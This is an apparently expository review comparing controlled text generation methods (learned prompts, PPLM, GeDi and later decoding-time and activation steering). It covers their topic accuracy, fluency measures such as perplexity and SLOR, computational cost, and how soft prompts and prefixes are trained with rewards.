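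Human judges also rated the text as more fluent. In the sentiment task, the average fluency of PPLM's text at its best setting rose from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5, but for the military topic it rose only from 3.54 to 3.63. The automatic results for topics are weaker evidence, because Gu and colleagues measured control by counting words from the same lists that the regulator uses. Those lists also contain ambiguous words, such as "tank" and "company", which can trigger steering at the wrong moment.

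The topic tests show how much the opening matters. On the topic of space, PPLM's best setting raised perplexity from 31 to 67 with openings such as "The pizza", but only from 41 to 44 with the 20 essay phrases, such as "In summary", for about the same number of list words. The formula predicts this, since reaching a topic takes a larger shift when the frozen model gives that topic a low probability. PPLM's slope was lower with the essay phrases for five of the six topics, all except computers.

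Steering less often can also help. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) applied activation steering to a random share of positions in Gemma 2-2B to make its text less toxic. Perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of positions steered. CAT-PAW's benefit may therefore come partly from leaving many tokens alone, not just from choosing the right ones to steer. Timing also matters for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), an adaptive schedule steered one such model at least as well as uniform steering and kept perplexity lower.

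### The same trade-off in newer models

Recent work mostly measures activation steering, and the trade-off persists in larger models. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared automatic steering of internal features with simple prompting on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering produced more of the wanted behaviour but reduced accuracy and coherence. On the smaller model, accuracy fell by 19.9 percentage points and coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. On the larger model, accuracy fell by 13.5 points and coherence fell from 4.9 to 3.9. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also reported lower coherence for steering, with a score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting.

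How quickly text gets worse as control gets stronger depends on the method. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) plotted success, fluency and relevance against strength. As strength increased, fluency fell sharply with methods that add a vector to the hidden states. The paper's own method, which increases the model's attention to a written instruction, achieved high success with only a small, gradual decline.

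The harm from stronger control also seems to depend on how natural the target is to the model. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters towards different types of question. For two of the types, fluency and format began to suffer at lower steering strengths than for the others. The paper tentatively suggests that this happened because the unsteered models were less likely to produce those types, as with PPLM's passages about pizza and space.

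*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by training a model from scratch with a separate input for control. During training, this input describes features of the upcoming text, so the model learns to use it as ordinary evidence about what comes next. The 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to steering than Pythia-2.8B, a comparable open model, without losing fluency. This method requires training a new model, so it can't be used to steer an existing one.

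## How fair was the comparison, and do its rankings hold up?

The 2021 comparison gave learned prompts several advantages. They were trained on the same scores later used to evaluate them and on the same model they later steered, while PPLM and GeDi ran on a much smaller model than the ones their developers had tuned them for. After the corrections that the published figures allow, the prompts' text is still far more predictable than GeDi's, but their lead in topic accuracy shrinks, and it disappears for the shortest prompts.

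### The topic classifier was also the reward

Guo and colleagues measured topic accuracy with the same zero-shot classifier whose score the prompt generator had learned to raise. If the classifier scores some topic in an odd way, the generator can learn to exploit that. PPLM and GeDi could not, because PPLM works from word lists and GeDi's guide learned from news articles.

This may have happened with the computers topic. Both of PPLM's published samples on it are plainly about computing, one explaining how to install Linux Mint and the other how to build a web browser. Yet PPLM's average is only 13.35, so the classifier may give low scores to text about software. The soft Q-learning prompts averaged between 66 and 76 on the same topic. Two samples are weak evidence, though, and many of PPLM's other texts may have been off topic.

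There are reasonable arguments for using the reward as the test. Soft Q-learning and policy gradient were both trained on the same reward, so it favours neither of them. Guo and colleagues also assumed that no collection of texts on the requested topics was available, since the method's purpose is to produce such texts. That rules out an ordinary topic classifier, which must be trained on them.

The methods also rank in the same order by the published samples as by the classifier. Of the 14 samples for each method, about 12 from soft Q-learning fit the requested topic, compared with 9 to 11 from GeDi and 4 to 6 from PPLM, depending on how strictly one reads them.

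Other groups tested their methods with classifiers trained on separate data. Krause and colleagues trained GeDi's guide on one half of the AG News articles and a classifier on the other half, because models trained on the same texts can pick up the same accidental patterns. The classifier labelled 74% of GeDi's texts as being on the requested topic. Dathathri and colleagues checked PPLM's sentiment control with a classifier trained on different film reviews. It labelled 52.2% of unsteered passages and 78.8% of those from the full method as having the requested sentiment, whereas human judges put the two shares at 19.3% and 73.7%. Both rank the full method higher, but the classifier's gap is about half as large as the human judges'.

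The five-token soft Q-learning prompts led GeDi by 15 points, but changing the classifier can move a score by that much. When Lorandi and Belz ran three topic classifiers on the same PPLM texts, the scores ranged from 65.9% to 81.9%, a spread of 16 points.

### The frozen model scored its own fluency

Guo and colleagues used distilled GPT-2 as the frozen model, and also to compute the fluency reward and measure perplexity. Text that follows a model's own probabilities tends to get a low perplexity from that model. Suppose the scoring model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A system that draws tokens in these proportions has a perplexity of 2.8. If it instead draws them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, its output is just as varied, but its perplexity rises to 3.7.

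A learned prompt changes only the frozen model's input, while GeDi directly changes the model's probabilities at every token. Perplexity under the frozen model therefore partly measures how much a method interferes with those probabilities, and GeDi would score worse even if its text read well.

Still, every method steered the same model, and PPLM uses the frozen model's original probabilities as its standard for plausible English. The choice of scorer also can't explain all of GeDi's high perplexity. Lorandi and Belz measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and with BLOOM 1B7, a model from a different family. GeDi steered GPT-2 XL in their tests, so one of the two scorers was its own frozen model. Its text on requested topics still had a perplexity of 112, compared with 28 for PPLM's.

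GeDi's decoding settings probably account for some of this. Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. The software shifts the logits so that the highest is 10, then divides the logit of any token already in the text by 1.2. If the leading token is a repeat, its logit drops to 8.3, which makes it about five times less likely relative to the others. Greedy decoding needs the penalty to avoid loops, but it also applies to words like "the" and "of", which predictable English repeats constantly.

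Lorandi and Belz combined the penalty with random sampling. Guo and colleagues don't list their settings for GeDi. Greedy decoding gives only one text per opening, so if GeDi wrote 100 texts per topic from 20 openings, as the prompted model did, it must have sampled too. Human judges gave GeDi's greedily decoded texts on four news topics an average quality score of 3.41 out of 4, just below the 3.50 for unsteered GPT2-XL. Those judges would very likely have scored the garbled GeDi samples from 2021 lower.

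PPLM's low perplexity may partly reflect its sampling settings. Dathathri and colleagues sampled each token from the ten most likely, while the prompted model sampled from the top 50. If Guo and colleagues kept PPLM's original setting, that alone would have made its text more predictable.

### What the experiment left out

Nobody rated the texts by hand. Ratings for a few hundred texts would have been enough to check the classifier, and Dathathri and colleagues had already shown how to collect them. Rating every text would have been expensive, because ten versions and seven topics, with 100 texts per topic for each version, come to about 7,000 texts. Prompt generation was also only one of several tasks on which Guo and colleagues demonstrated their algorithm.

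The results also lack repeated training runs and error bars. Scoring 100 texts per topic does limit sampling error. With scores between 0 and 100, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is at most 5 points for one topic, about 2 for an average over seven topics, and 2.7 for the difference between two such averages. GeDi trails the prompts by 15 to 29 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain. The differences between soft Q-learning and policy gradient are 3 to 5 points, only one to two standard errors.

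These calculations don't account for chance variation between training runs, and a new run might find a better or worse prompt. Only repeated training can measure that variation. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the prompt experiment. Guo and colleagues mention a 2022 successor, RLPrompt, but three of them also worked on it, so it isn't independent.

The paper also omits two comparisons that would have been easy to run, including one with the unsteered model. Leaving out the unsteered model doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, which is what Guo and colleagues wanted to establish.

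The lack of a hand-written topic prompt is harder to excuse, since the paper recommends prompts as an easy way to control a model. Someone who wants text about space could put "This text is about space" before "In summary". The closest substitute tested, a generator that only imitated noisy texts full of topic words, scored 32.65. But those texts combined topics and keywords at random, and a person would choose more carefully. The experiment shows that reward improves learned prompts, but not that prompts need to be learned.

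### PPLM and GeDi on a smaller model

PPLM's developers chose their settings for a model about four times as large as distilled GPT-2, and GeDi's developers chose theirs for one about 18 times as large. The difference in size matters most for PPLM, because its step size has to suit the particular model's hidden states. The PPLM samples show nearly the same essay for several different topics, which is what too small a step would produce.

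Krause and colleagues put more effort into PPLM when they compared it with GeDi. They tried five step sizes between 0.04 and 0.35 on GPT2-XL and kept the one that best balanced control and quality. They also changed the training data for PPLM's sentiment classifier, partly on the advice of PPLM's developers. Guo and colleagues describe tuning the reward scale and the sampling for both of their reinforcement-learning algorithms, but mention no tuning for PPLM or GeDi.

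Researchers commonly run released code unchanged, as Lorandi and Belz also did, and this protects them from the suspicion that they tuned a rival method badly. Another strength of the 2021 design is that it uses one frozen model throughout, so a better base model can't explain any method's lead. But the prompt generator was adapted to that model throughout its training, while the other two methods weren't adapted to it at all.

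### Did split words cause GeDi's low scores?

Guo and colleagues suggest that GeDi's accuracy was low on two topics because the topic names were split, but they don't say which two. GeDi's lowest scores were 9.32 for computers and 12.46 for science, followed by 18.69 for religion.

This explanation can't account for the science score, because "science" was one of the four topic words used to train the guide, and Krause and colleagues state that all four were single tokens. The split words may have been "computers" and "religion".

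A likely explanation is that "science" covers different topics for the guide and the classifier. In AG News, the science category also includes technology. GeDi's two published samples for science are about networking skills and Linux desktop computing, which would suit that category but are a poor match for "science" in the ordinary sense. Lorandi and Belz's results fit this explanation. They judged GeDi with classifiers trained on AG News, and every system scored highest on Science/Technology, so GeDi's score there must have been above its overall average of 84%. The frozen model was also larger, so the classifier may not be the only reason for the difference.

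Leaving out GeDi's two weakest topics, computers and science, gives the following averages:

| Method | Topic accuracy, all seven topics | Topic accuracy, five topics | Perplexity, five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 20.68 | 18.51 | 13.25 |
| GeDi | 45.96 | 59.98 | 128.87 |
| Soft Q-learning, 5 tokens | 60.79 | 57.98 | 25.89 |
| Soft Q-learning, 10 tokens | 70.58 | 67.45 | 27.07 |
| Soft Q-learning, 15 tokens | 74.61 | 73.25 | 29.11 |

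GeDi is now 2 points ahead of the five-token prompts, but still 7 points behind the ten-token prompts and 13 behind the longest ones. Its perplexity is still more than four times that of prompts of any length. Leaving out computers and religion instead changes little. GeDi and the five-token prompts both average 58.7, and the longer prompts stay ahead.

In the full results, the prompts' overall lead over GeDi comes mostly from computers, science and religion. GeDi beats the five-token soft Q-learning prompts on the other four topics (legal, politics, space and military). It also beats the longest prompts on politics and military.

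The recomputed averages overstate GeDi's performance because they leave out its worst topics. GeDi's success with politics doesn't help someone who needs text about religion. The median topic score, which no single extreme score can move very far, is clearly better for the five-token prompts (66.4) than for GeDi (40.5). GeDi is therefore competitive on topics that its guide handles well, but the learned prompts work on more topics.

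### Twelve systems under shared conditions

Lorandi and Belz looked for systems to compare in the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten of the systems came with both code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added two common baselines from outside the archive and two instruction-tuned chat models, making twelve. Each system continued openings from four datasets with three random seeds. Lorandi and Belz scored sentiment with three classifiers, topic with another three, and keywords by checking which of the requested words appeared in the text.

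Guo and colleagues' prompt generator was not among the twelve, so the study neither supports nor contradicts its scores. The study does provide a second comparison of PPLM and GeDi. The table shows topic control for the five specialised systems. Prior CTG steers a GPT-2 model with a learned prefix of vectors.

| System | News topics tested | Topic control | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
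| Prior CTG | all four | 84.3% | 152.5 | 11.1 |
| GeDi | all four | 84.0% | 112.4 | 11.5 |
| PPLM | Science/Technology | 72.1% | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Science/Technology | 62.0% | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| CTRL | all except World | 40.6% | 17.9 | 15.0 |

As in 2021, GeDi controls the topic better than PPLM but writes much less predictable text. The 12-point difference in control probably understates GeDi's advantage. PPLM has no word lists for sports, business or world news, so Lorandi and Belz could test it only on Science/Technology, the easiest topic. They also put the name of the attribute before the opening in PPLM's input, which gave PPLM a simple hand-written prompt in addition to its usual steering. The score doesn't separate the effects of the two.

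The study has its own biases. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, as was GeDi's guide, so they may share accidental patterns from that data. Krause and colleagues had avoided this problem by splitting the data. Each system also used the base model its developers had chosen, so GeDi steered a model more than four times as large as PPLM's. The averages weight each dataset by size, so 5,000 neutral openings from web pages make up 69% of the result, and the 35 openings from PPLM's own tests only 0.5%.

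Lorandi and Belz also compared their control scores with those in the original papers and found a correlation of 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation is based on eight pairs of scores and is not statistically significant. One pair has an outsized influence on it. The original DExperts paper reported 95.4% for sentiment control, while Lorandi and Belz measured 50.5%, about what guessing between positive and negative would give.

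The settings they list for DExperts include an alpha of 0.0. Alpha multiplies the contribution of the two guiding models, so a value of zero would switch the steering off. Without this pair the correlation is 0.74, though seven pairs are still very few. None of the eight pairs concerns topic control by PPLM or GeDi, so we can infer little about the 2021 ranking from the low correlation. It better illustrates how much a single setting can matter when one group runs another's code.

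### Perplexity and SLOR

Lorandi and Belz object to perplexity because a scoring model may find good text improbable merely because the words are rare. *GenAug*, a study of data for training text generators, has a simple example: *GenAug* (2020) notes that "Zimbabwe" is a less frequent word than "France" but just as fluent. The alternative in both studies is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. Pauls and Klein proposed it in 2012 for modelling how acceptable a sentence is, according to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). For a text S of |S| tokens, the formula is

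SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · [ ln p(S) − ln p_u(S) ]

Here p(S) is the probability of the text under a language model, and p_u(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context. SLOR measures how much context raises the average token's probability above its base rate, and a higher score is better.

Suppose two four-token sentences differ only in their last word. The first three tokens each have a probability of 1/10 in context and a base rate of 1/100. The last word is "France" in one sentence, with a probability of 1/100 in context and a base rate of 1/10,000, and "Zimbabwe" in the other, with a probability of 1/10,000 and a base rate of 1/1,000,000. The perplexity is 18 for the sentence with "France" and 56 for the one with "Zimbabwe". SLOR is 2.88 for both, because context makes either last word a hundred times more likely than its base rate.

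Human ratings give SLOR some support. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) compared automatic measures with people's fluency ratings for shortened sentences. SLOR correlated with the ratings more closely than log-probability per token, which ranks single texts exactly as perplexity does. It also did slightly better than measures that compare a sentence with several human-written versions. Passages from a steered model are longer and contain different kinds of errors, so SLOR's advantage may be smaller for them.

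Lorandi and Belz found that perplexity and SLOR rank systems very differently, but most of the disagreement comes from the chat models. Falcon 40B had the worst perplexity on topic control, above 3,000, yet it ranked ahead of GeDi on SLOR. Among the five specialised systems, only PPLM and CAT-PAW change places. PPLM stays ahead of GeDi on both measures, so that part of the 2021 fluency ranking doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

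Besides rare words, a few broken texts may contribute to the disagreement, because they can dominate an average perplexity. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 10,000, the average is about 130. SLOR uses logarithms, which reduces the influence of such extremes.

SLOR does not guard against repetition and can even reward it. After "orbit orbit orbit", a model may give another "orbit" a probability of 50%. If the word's base rate is one in 100,000, the repeated word adds 10.8 to the sum inside the brackets. A "the" with the same probability in context and a base rate of 5% adds only 2.3, although both tokens affect perplexity equally. CTRL had the best SLOR in the topic test, but only 8.5% of the three-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 67% for PPLM and 89% for GeDi. Rescoring the 2021 texts with SLOR would therefore not settle whether the good fluency score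 for PPLM's repetitive passages was justified.

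## How much does each method slow generation down?

A learned prompt adds almost nothing to a frozen model's generation time. In three published tests, PPLM took about 40 to 80 times as long as generation without decoding-time steering. GeDi took 15 times as long in one test and 1.6 times as long in another, mainly because the frozen models differed in size. But the prompt takes time to train, so it saves time overall only if it is used to generate enough text.

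### The work behind each token

An unsteered model makes one forward pass for each token it writes. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, estimate the arithmetic in such a pass as

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 · L · n · d

Here N is the number of weights outside the embedding table, L the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the context and d the length of the hidden vectors. The first term is the fixed amount of computation needed to run the text through the weights, and the second is the computation needed to attend to earlier tokens.

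A learned prompt affects only n. The distilled GPT-2 that Guo and colleagues steered has 6 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so N is about 42 million and the first term is about 85 million operations. A prompt of 15 tokens adds about 138,000 operations (2 × 6 × 15 × 768) for each new token, an increase of 0.16%.

The model also has to process the prompt once. The delay is small because the model can process the prompt and the opening in the same pass, since both are known in advance. A server can avoid even this delay with prefix caching, which stores the prompt's keys and values and reuses them for every request, whatever opening follows. For the distilled GPT-2, the cached keys and values for a 15-token prompt take up well under a megabyte.

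Prefix caching saves little time with such a short prompt, but it matters more for long written prompts. When Lorandi and Belz gave the chat model Falcon 40B two worked examples before each topic request, the average time per text rose from 1.35 to 2.91 seconds. Caching could remove any increase due to reprocessing the examples for every text, but not any due to longer answers.

GeDi adds two passes of its guide for every token. They don't depend on each other, so the hardware can run them side by side. PPLM's extra passes go through the frozen model itself. Each update takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which Deng and Raffel count as two forward passes, and one more forward pass follows the last update. For u updates, the total is

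u + 2u + 1 = 3u + 1 forward passes

Deng and Raffel assume a single update and arrive at 4. The total rises to 10 with the 3 updates used in PPLM's topic experiments, and to 31 with PPLM's maximum of 10 updates. These totals are somewhat too high, since about half of a normal backward pass goes into gradients for the weights, which PPLM can skip. Without them, the total is 7 for 3 updates and 21 for 10. But PPLM can't run the updates in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the one before.

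### Three sets of timings

| Study | Unit | PPLM | GeDi | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | seconds per sentence | 5.58 | 1.05 | 0.07 (learned prompt) |
| Krause and colleagues | seconds per token | 3.116 | 0.095 | 0.060 (unsteered GPT2-XL) |
| Lorandi and Belz, topic control | seconds per text | 11.71 | 3.15 | 0.31 (Prior CTG) |

The rows use different units, so times can only be compared within a row. PPLM took 80 times as long as the reference in the first row, 52 times in the second and 38 times in the third. GeDi took 15, 1.6 and 10 times as long, respectively.

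In the first row, all three methods steered the distilled GPT-2. The reference speed is that of the model with a learned prompt in front of the input. Guo and colleagues say this is as fast as ordinary generation.

Krause and colleagues timed GPT2-XL generating texts of 256 tokens. At the speeds they measured, a text takes 15 seconds without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and over 13 minutes with PPLM. They ran PPLM with 10 updates per token, the most that its developers used. With the 3 updates used in the original topic experiments, PPLM needs 10 passes per token instead of 31, and would probably have been about 17 times slower than the unsteered model instead of 52.

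The third row is the hardest to interpret, because each system ran on the model its developers had chosen and had its own length limit. The fairest comparison is between PPLM and Prior CTG, which steers with a learned prefix of vectors. Both used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with a limit of 50 tokens, on the same type of graphics processor. GeDi used GPT2-XL with a limit of 100 tokens, so much of its tenfold gap to Prior CTG comes from using a larger model to generate longer texts. If steering slowed GPT2-XL by a factor of 1.6, as in the second row, the unsteered model would have taken about 2 of GeDi's 3.15 seconds.

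DisCup, a method that learns soft prompts, took 0.50 seconds per text on sentiment control. This is much faster than PPLM, but DisCup's texts had at most 20 tokens. DExperts was faster, at 0.19 seconds, but it was run with the setting that would have switched its steering off.

The number of passes doesn't explain all of these timings. PPLM took 37.42 seconds per text for sentiment, three times as long as for topics, even though it made only 3 updates per token instead of 10. One possible explanation is that the sentiment texts were longer, since the 50-token limit is listed only in the topic settings.

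BOLT was the slowest system, taking 22.80 seconds for sentiment and 288.69 seconds when it had to include given keywords. Like PPLM, it runs a new optimisation for every text, adjusting the logits each time, whereas a learned prompt is optimised only once.

Falcon 40B, following a plain instruction, wrote a text faster than PPLM or GeDi did, but it ran on a more powerful processor and is much larger. Its weights take up about 84 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 for PPLM's model and 9.4 for GeDi's frozen model and two guides, one for topics and one for sentiment.

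### Why GeDi was 15 times slower in one study and 1.6 times in another

GeDi adds the same amount of computation whatever model it steers. Two passes of its 345-million-parameter guide take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass of a 690-million-parameter model. Steering the distilled GPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, therefore takes about (82 + 690) / 82 = 9.4 times the computation of running the frozen model alone. For GPT2-XL, which has 1,500 million parameters, the ratio is (1,500 + 690) / 1,500, or about 1.5.

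The second estimate is close to the measured 1.6, but the first is well below the measured 15. GeDi also computes and filters class probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token, which adds proportionally more time when the frozen model takes almost no time to run. Differences in sentence length may also have contributed. Deng and Raffel's rule, which leaves out the embedding table, gives 15 for the distilled GPT-2 and 1.4 for GPT2-XL. The exact match with the first measurement is probably partly luck, since running time on a graphics processor depends on more than the amount of arithmetic.

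By contrast, PPLM's slowdown relative to unsteered generation hardly changes with model size, because all of its extra passes go through the frozen model. If that model is ten times as large, each pass takes about ten times as much compute, but so does unsteered generation. This also explains why GeDi was 33 times faster than PPLM on GPT2-XL but only 5 times faster on the distilled GPT-2.

Guo and colleagues write that dedicated steering methods are often "orders-of-magnitude slower" than generation with a prompt. That is a fair description of PPLM, at least with many updates per token, but it is true of GeDi only when the frozen model is small.

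### The overhead of later decoding-time methods

Like GeDi, most later methods of this kind leave the frozen model's internals alone and add a second model that scores possible continuations. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) trains a small GPT-2 to predict how well an unfinished text fits the wanted property. At each step, it scores the frozen model's top candidates for the next token, usually 20, and adds a multiple of each score to that candidate's logit. The scorer works from left to right and keeps its earlier keys and values, so at each step it processes only the 20 new tokens instead of the whole text 20 times.

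Deng and Raffel calculated the total arithmetic per token, relative to unsteered generation, for a model with 774 million parameters and one with 65 billion:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, one update | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |

On the large model, every method except PPLM needs close to the same amount of computation as a learned prompt. These figures are calculations, however, and RAD also has to store and copy separate keys and values for each candidate, which uses memory and adds time that the table doesn't include. The LLaMA figures are calculated for guides the size of GPT-2 models, but GeDi's existing guide wouldn't work with LLaMA because LLaMA's vocabulary differs from GPT-2's.

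A guide that stays small may also steer less well. RAD can use a guide whose vocabulary differs from the frozen model's, and Deng and Raffel tested how well it reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large and LLaMA 65B. They generated 25 continuations of each opening and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. At the same steering strength, the average of these scores fell from 0.384 to 0.148 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.337 to 0.232 on LLaMA 65B. They suspect that LLaMA's different tokenization made the guide's scores less accurate, and they recommend using a small guide from the same family as the frozen model.

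Measured overheads tend to be higher than 1 to 3%, because many newer methods use guides about as large as the model they steer. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) transfers safe behaviour from one model to another by mixing their next-token predictions, even when their vocabularies differ. Its default setting made generation 4.6 to 6.6 times slower. A faster setting, which considers one candidate instead of three, reduced the slowdown to about 2 times and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain. Proxy Tuning, which shifts a model's logits by the difference between those of a tuned and an untuned smaller model, slowed generation by an amount in the same range as ALIGNBEAM's default setting.

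Like RAD, *ARGS* (2024) scores each leading candidate token with a reward model and adds the score to the candidate's log-probability. Each generated token therefore requires one pass of the frozen model, plus one reward calculation per candidate. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ARGS takes an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. The reward correction that the paper proposes adds only about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

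One way to reduce the slowdown is to choose between blocks of text instead of single tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a scorer that estimates from an unfinished text the reward the finished text will get. The scorer can be called once per token, or it can score whole blocks. In the block version, the frozen model generates several candidate blocks of, say, 32 tokens, and the method keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The usual alternative, best-of-K, generates K complete texts and keeps the one with the highest reward.

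For the same K, the block version and best-of-K take about the same amount of computation, but the block version can use a smaller K. When the reward was the length of the response, 6 candidates per block did about as well as 50 complete texts. The reader also gets the first block as soon as the scorer has chosen it, whereas best-of-K has to finish all its texts first. On helpfulness and harmlessness, though, the block version didn't quite match best-of-K.

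*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients, as PPLM does, but calculates them through a reward model and intervenes only where the frozen model is uncertain about what comes next. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was moderately slower than the fastest alternatives for short answers and among the most efficient for long ones. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) use a small model to draft candidate text, which a reward model and the large model then assess. They report up to 28% less delay on reasoning problems.

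### When does training a prompt pay off?

None of the timings for learned prompts include training. If training takes T seconds, and a text takes t_d seconds with a decoding-time method and t_p with the prompt, the prompt has saved time overall after

n = T / (t_d − t_p) texts

Suppose training takes 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. In the 2021 experiment, the prompt saved 5.51 seconds per sentence compared with PPLM and 0.98 seconds compared with GeDi. At those rates, the time saved would equal the training time after about 6,500 sentences compared with PPLM and 37,000 compared with GeDi. These are totals across all seven topics, because one training run covers them all.

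During training, the frozen model has to write continuations for roughly 50,000 batches. Even if it wrote each whole batch in the 0.07 seconds that one sentence takes, this would take about an hour. Training also includes updating the generator and scoring the continuations with a classifier that has five times as many parameters as the frozen model, which both add time.

By this measure, the 2021 evaluation was too small to justify learning prompts. At the published speeds, generating its 700 texts per method would take about 65 minutes with PPLM, 12 minutes with GeDi, and 49 seconds with the learned prompts, but training the prompts very likely took longer than the time they saved. A service that generates thousands of texts a day would make up the training time within days.

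Decoding-time methods can require training too. GeDi's topic guide took several hours to train on one graphics processor, though anyone can now download it. The 7-billion-parameter guide in *GenARM* (2024), a later method, took 12,162 seconds (about 3.4 hours) to train. A fair calculation subtracts this training time from T. If GeDi's user had to spend 5 hours training a guide, the break-even point in the example would drop from 37,000 sentences to about 18,000.

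A larger frozen model slows prompt training because it generates all the trial continuations. It also slows PPLM by about the same factor, so the break-even point against PPLM stays roughly the same. GeDi's extra time per token doesn't change, so if a larger model raised training time from 10 hours to 100, the break-even point against GeDi would rise to about 370,000 sentences.

The formula counts only machine time. A person waiting for a sentence will notice the difference between 0.07 and 5.58 seconds, whether or not faster generation has saved as much time as the training took.

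### What a change of topic, reward or model requires

The break-even point also assumes that the prompt stays useful for long enough. Each method reacts differently when the task changes:

| Change | Learned prompt | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | Train again | Write a new word list | Often just a new topic word, if it is a single token |
| New kind of property, such as sentiment | Train again with a new reward | Train a small classifier | Train a new guide |
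| New frozen model | Train again, or test whether the old prompt still works | Keep the word list but retune the step size; retrain any classifier | Keep the guide if the vocabulary is the same |

PPLM's classifiers can't be reused with a new model because they take the old model's hidden states as input, whereas GeDi's guide can because it takes only text. The code that Krause and colleagues released includes a version that steers GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

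A word list or an existing guide will therefore usually take less computing time for someone who changes topics often or wants only a few hundred texts on each. But new topic words don't always work with GeDi. Krause and colleagues found they worked very well after short, neutral openings such as "In a shocking finding", but less well after longer ones.

Later scorers are even more flexible. Mudgal and colleagues trained one on the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models and used it, without retraining, to steer two other PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-K. They also combined two scorers during generation, a change that would require retraining a learned prompt. Rewarding helpful and harmless answers had made the responses longer, and adding a score that penalised length returned them to their normal length but made them somewhat less helpful.

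## What changes when the prompt is made of continuous vectors?

With a soft prompt, backpropagation can compute how each trainable number affects the probability of a text the frozen model has written, and reinforcement learning can combine these gradients with a reward. Simpler training methods can also use backpropagation, and they control sentiment and topic nearly as well as reinforcement learning does. The case for learning from reward is stronger in mathematics, where a program can check an answer but can't show how to improve it.

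### Where the vectors enter

The simplest soft prompt is a sequence of vectors fed to the model's first layer in place of token embeddings. In GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, each vector has 1,024 numbers. A soft prompt of 20 vectors therefore has 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 trainable numbers, or 0.006% of the model's parameter count. Each frozen layer processes these vectors as if they were tokens, computing a key and a value for each one.

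Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, skip that computation and train the keys and values themselves. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so a prefix with 20 positions has

20 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 983,040

trainable numbers, or 0.28% of the model. PPLM adjusts the same kind of numbers, but for real tokens and anew for every text. A prefix adds keys and values that belong to no token, and training finds them once.

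A soft prompt can do anything that a discrete prompt of the same length can, because the embeddings of real words are among the vectors it can contain. A prefix is even more flexible, because it can hold any keys and values the model would compute from a soft prompt, and many others. In Li and Liang's tests, prefixes with 0.1% as many trainable parameters as the full model matched full training at describing data tables. They did slightly worse at summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 37.25 for full training.

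This flexibility can make training unstable. Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they trained a smaller matrix and a network that expands it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix. For the same reason, *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) produces its soft prompt vectors with an LSTM, a recurrent network. Published parameter counts may therefore cover only the parameters a user has to store, which can be far fewer than those adjusted in training.

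A soft prompt can also start from words. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* describes methods that begin with a discrete prompt that was written or previously discovered. A soft prompt for the topic of space could start as the embeddings of "comet asteroid spaceship", and training could then move each vector away from its word's embedding.

### How a reward trains the vectors

In the 2021 experiment, the policy was the prompt generator, and the frozen model was part of its environment. A soft prompt needs no generator, so the policy is the frozen model together with the soft prompt. Its actions are the tokens of the continuation, but training changes only the prompt.

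Let P be the soft prompt, x the opening, y a continuation and R(y) its reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward:

J(P) = Σ_y p(y | P, x) · R(y)

The sum runs over every possible continuation, which is far too many to list. Changing P affects the probabilities but not the reward of any given text, so the gradient of J is Σ_y R(y) · ∇p(y | P, x). The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p can be replaced with p · ∇log p:

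∇J(P) = Σ_y p(y | P, x) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | P, x) = E[ R(y) · ∇log p(y | P, x) ]

This is an average over continuations that the model writes itself, so a handful of samples can estimate it. For each sample,

log p(y | P, x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | P, x, y₁…y_{t−1})

The frozen model calculates this sum in one forward pass over the finished text. A backward pass then computes the gradient with respect to P through the frozen layers, whose weights affect the gradient but don't change. Gradients still can't pass through sampling, but the formula uses only the gradient of the probability of the tokens, which are fixed once the text exists.

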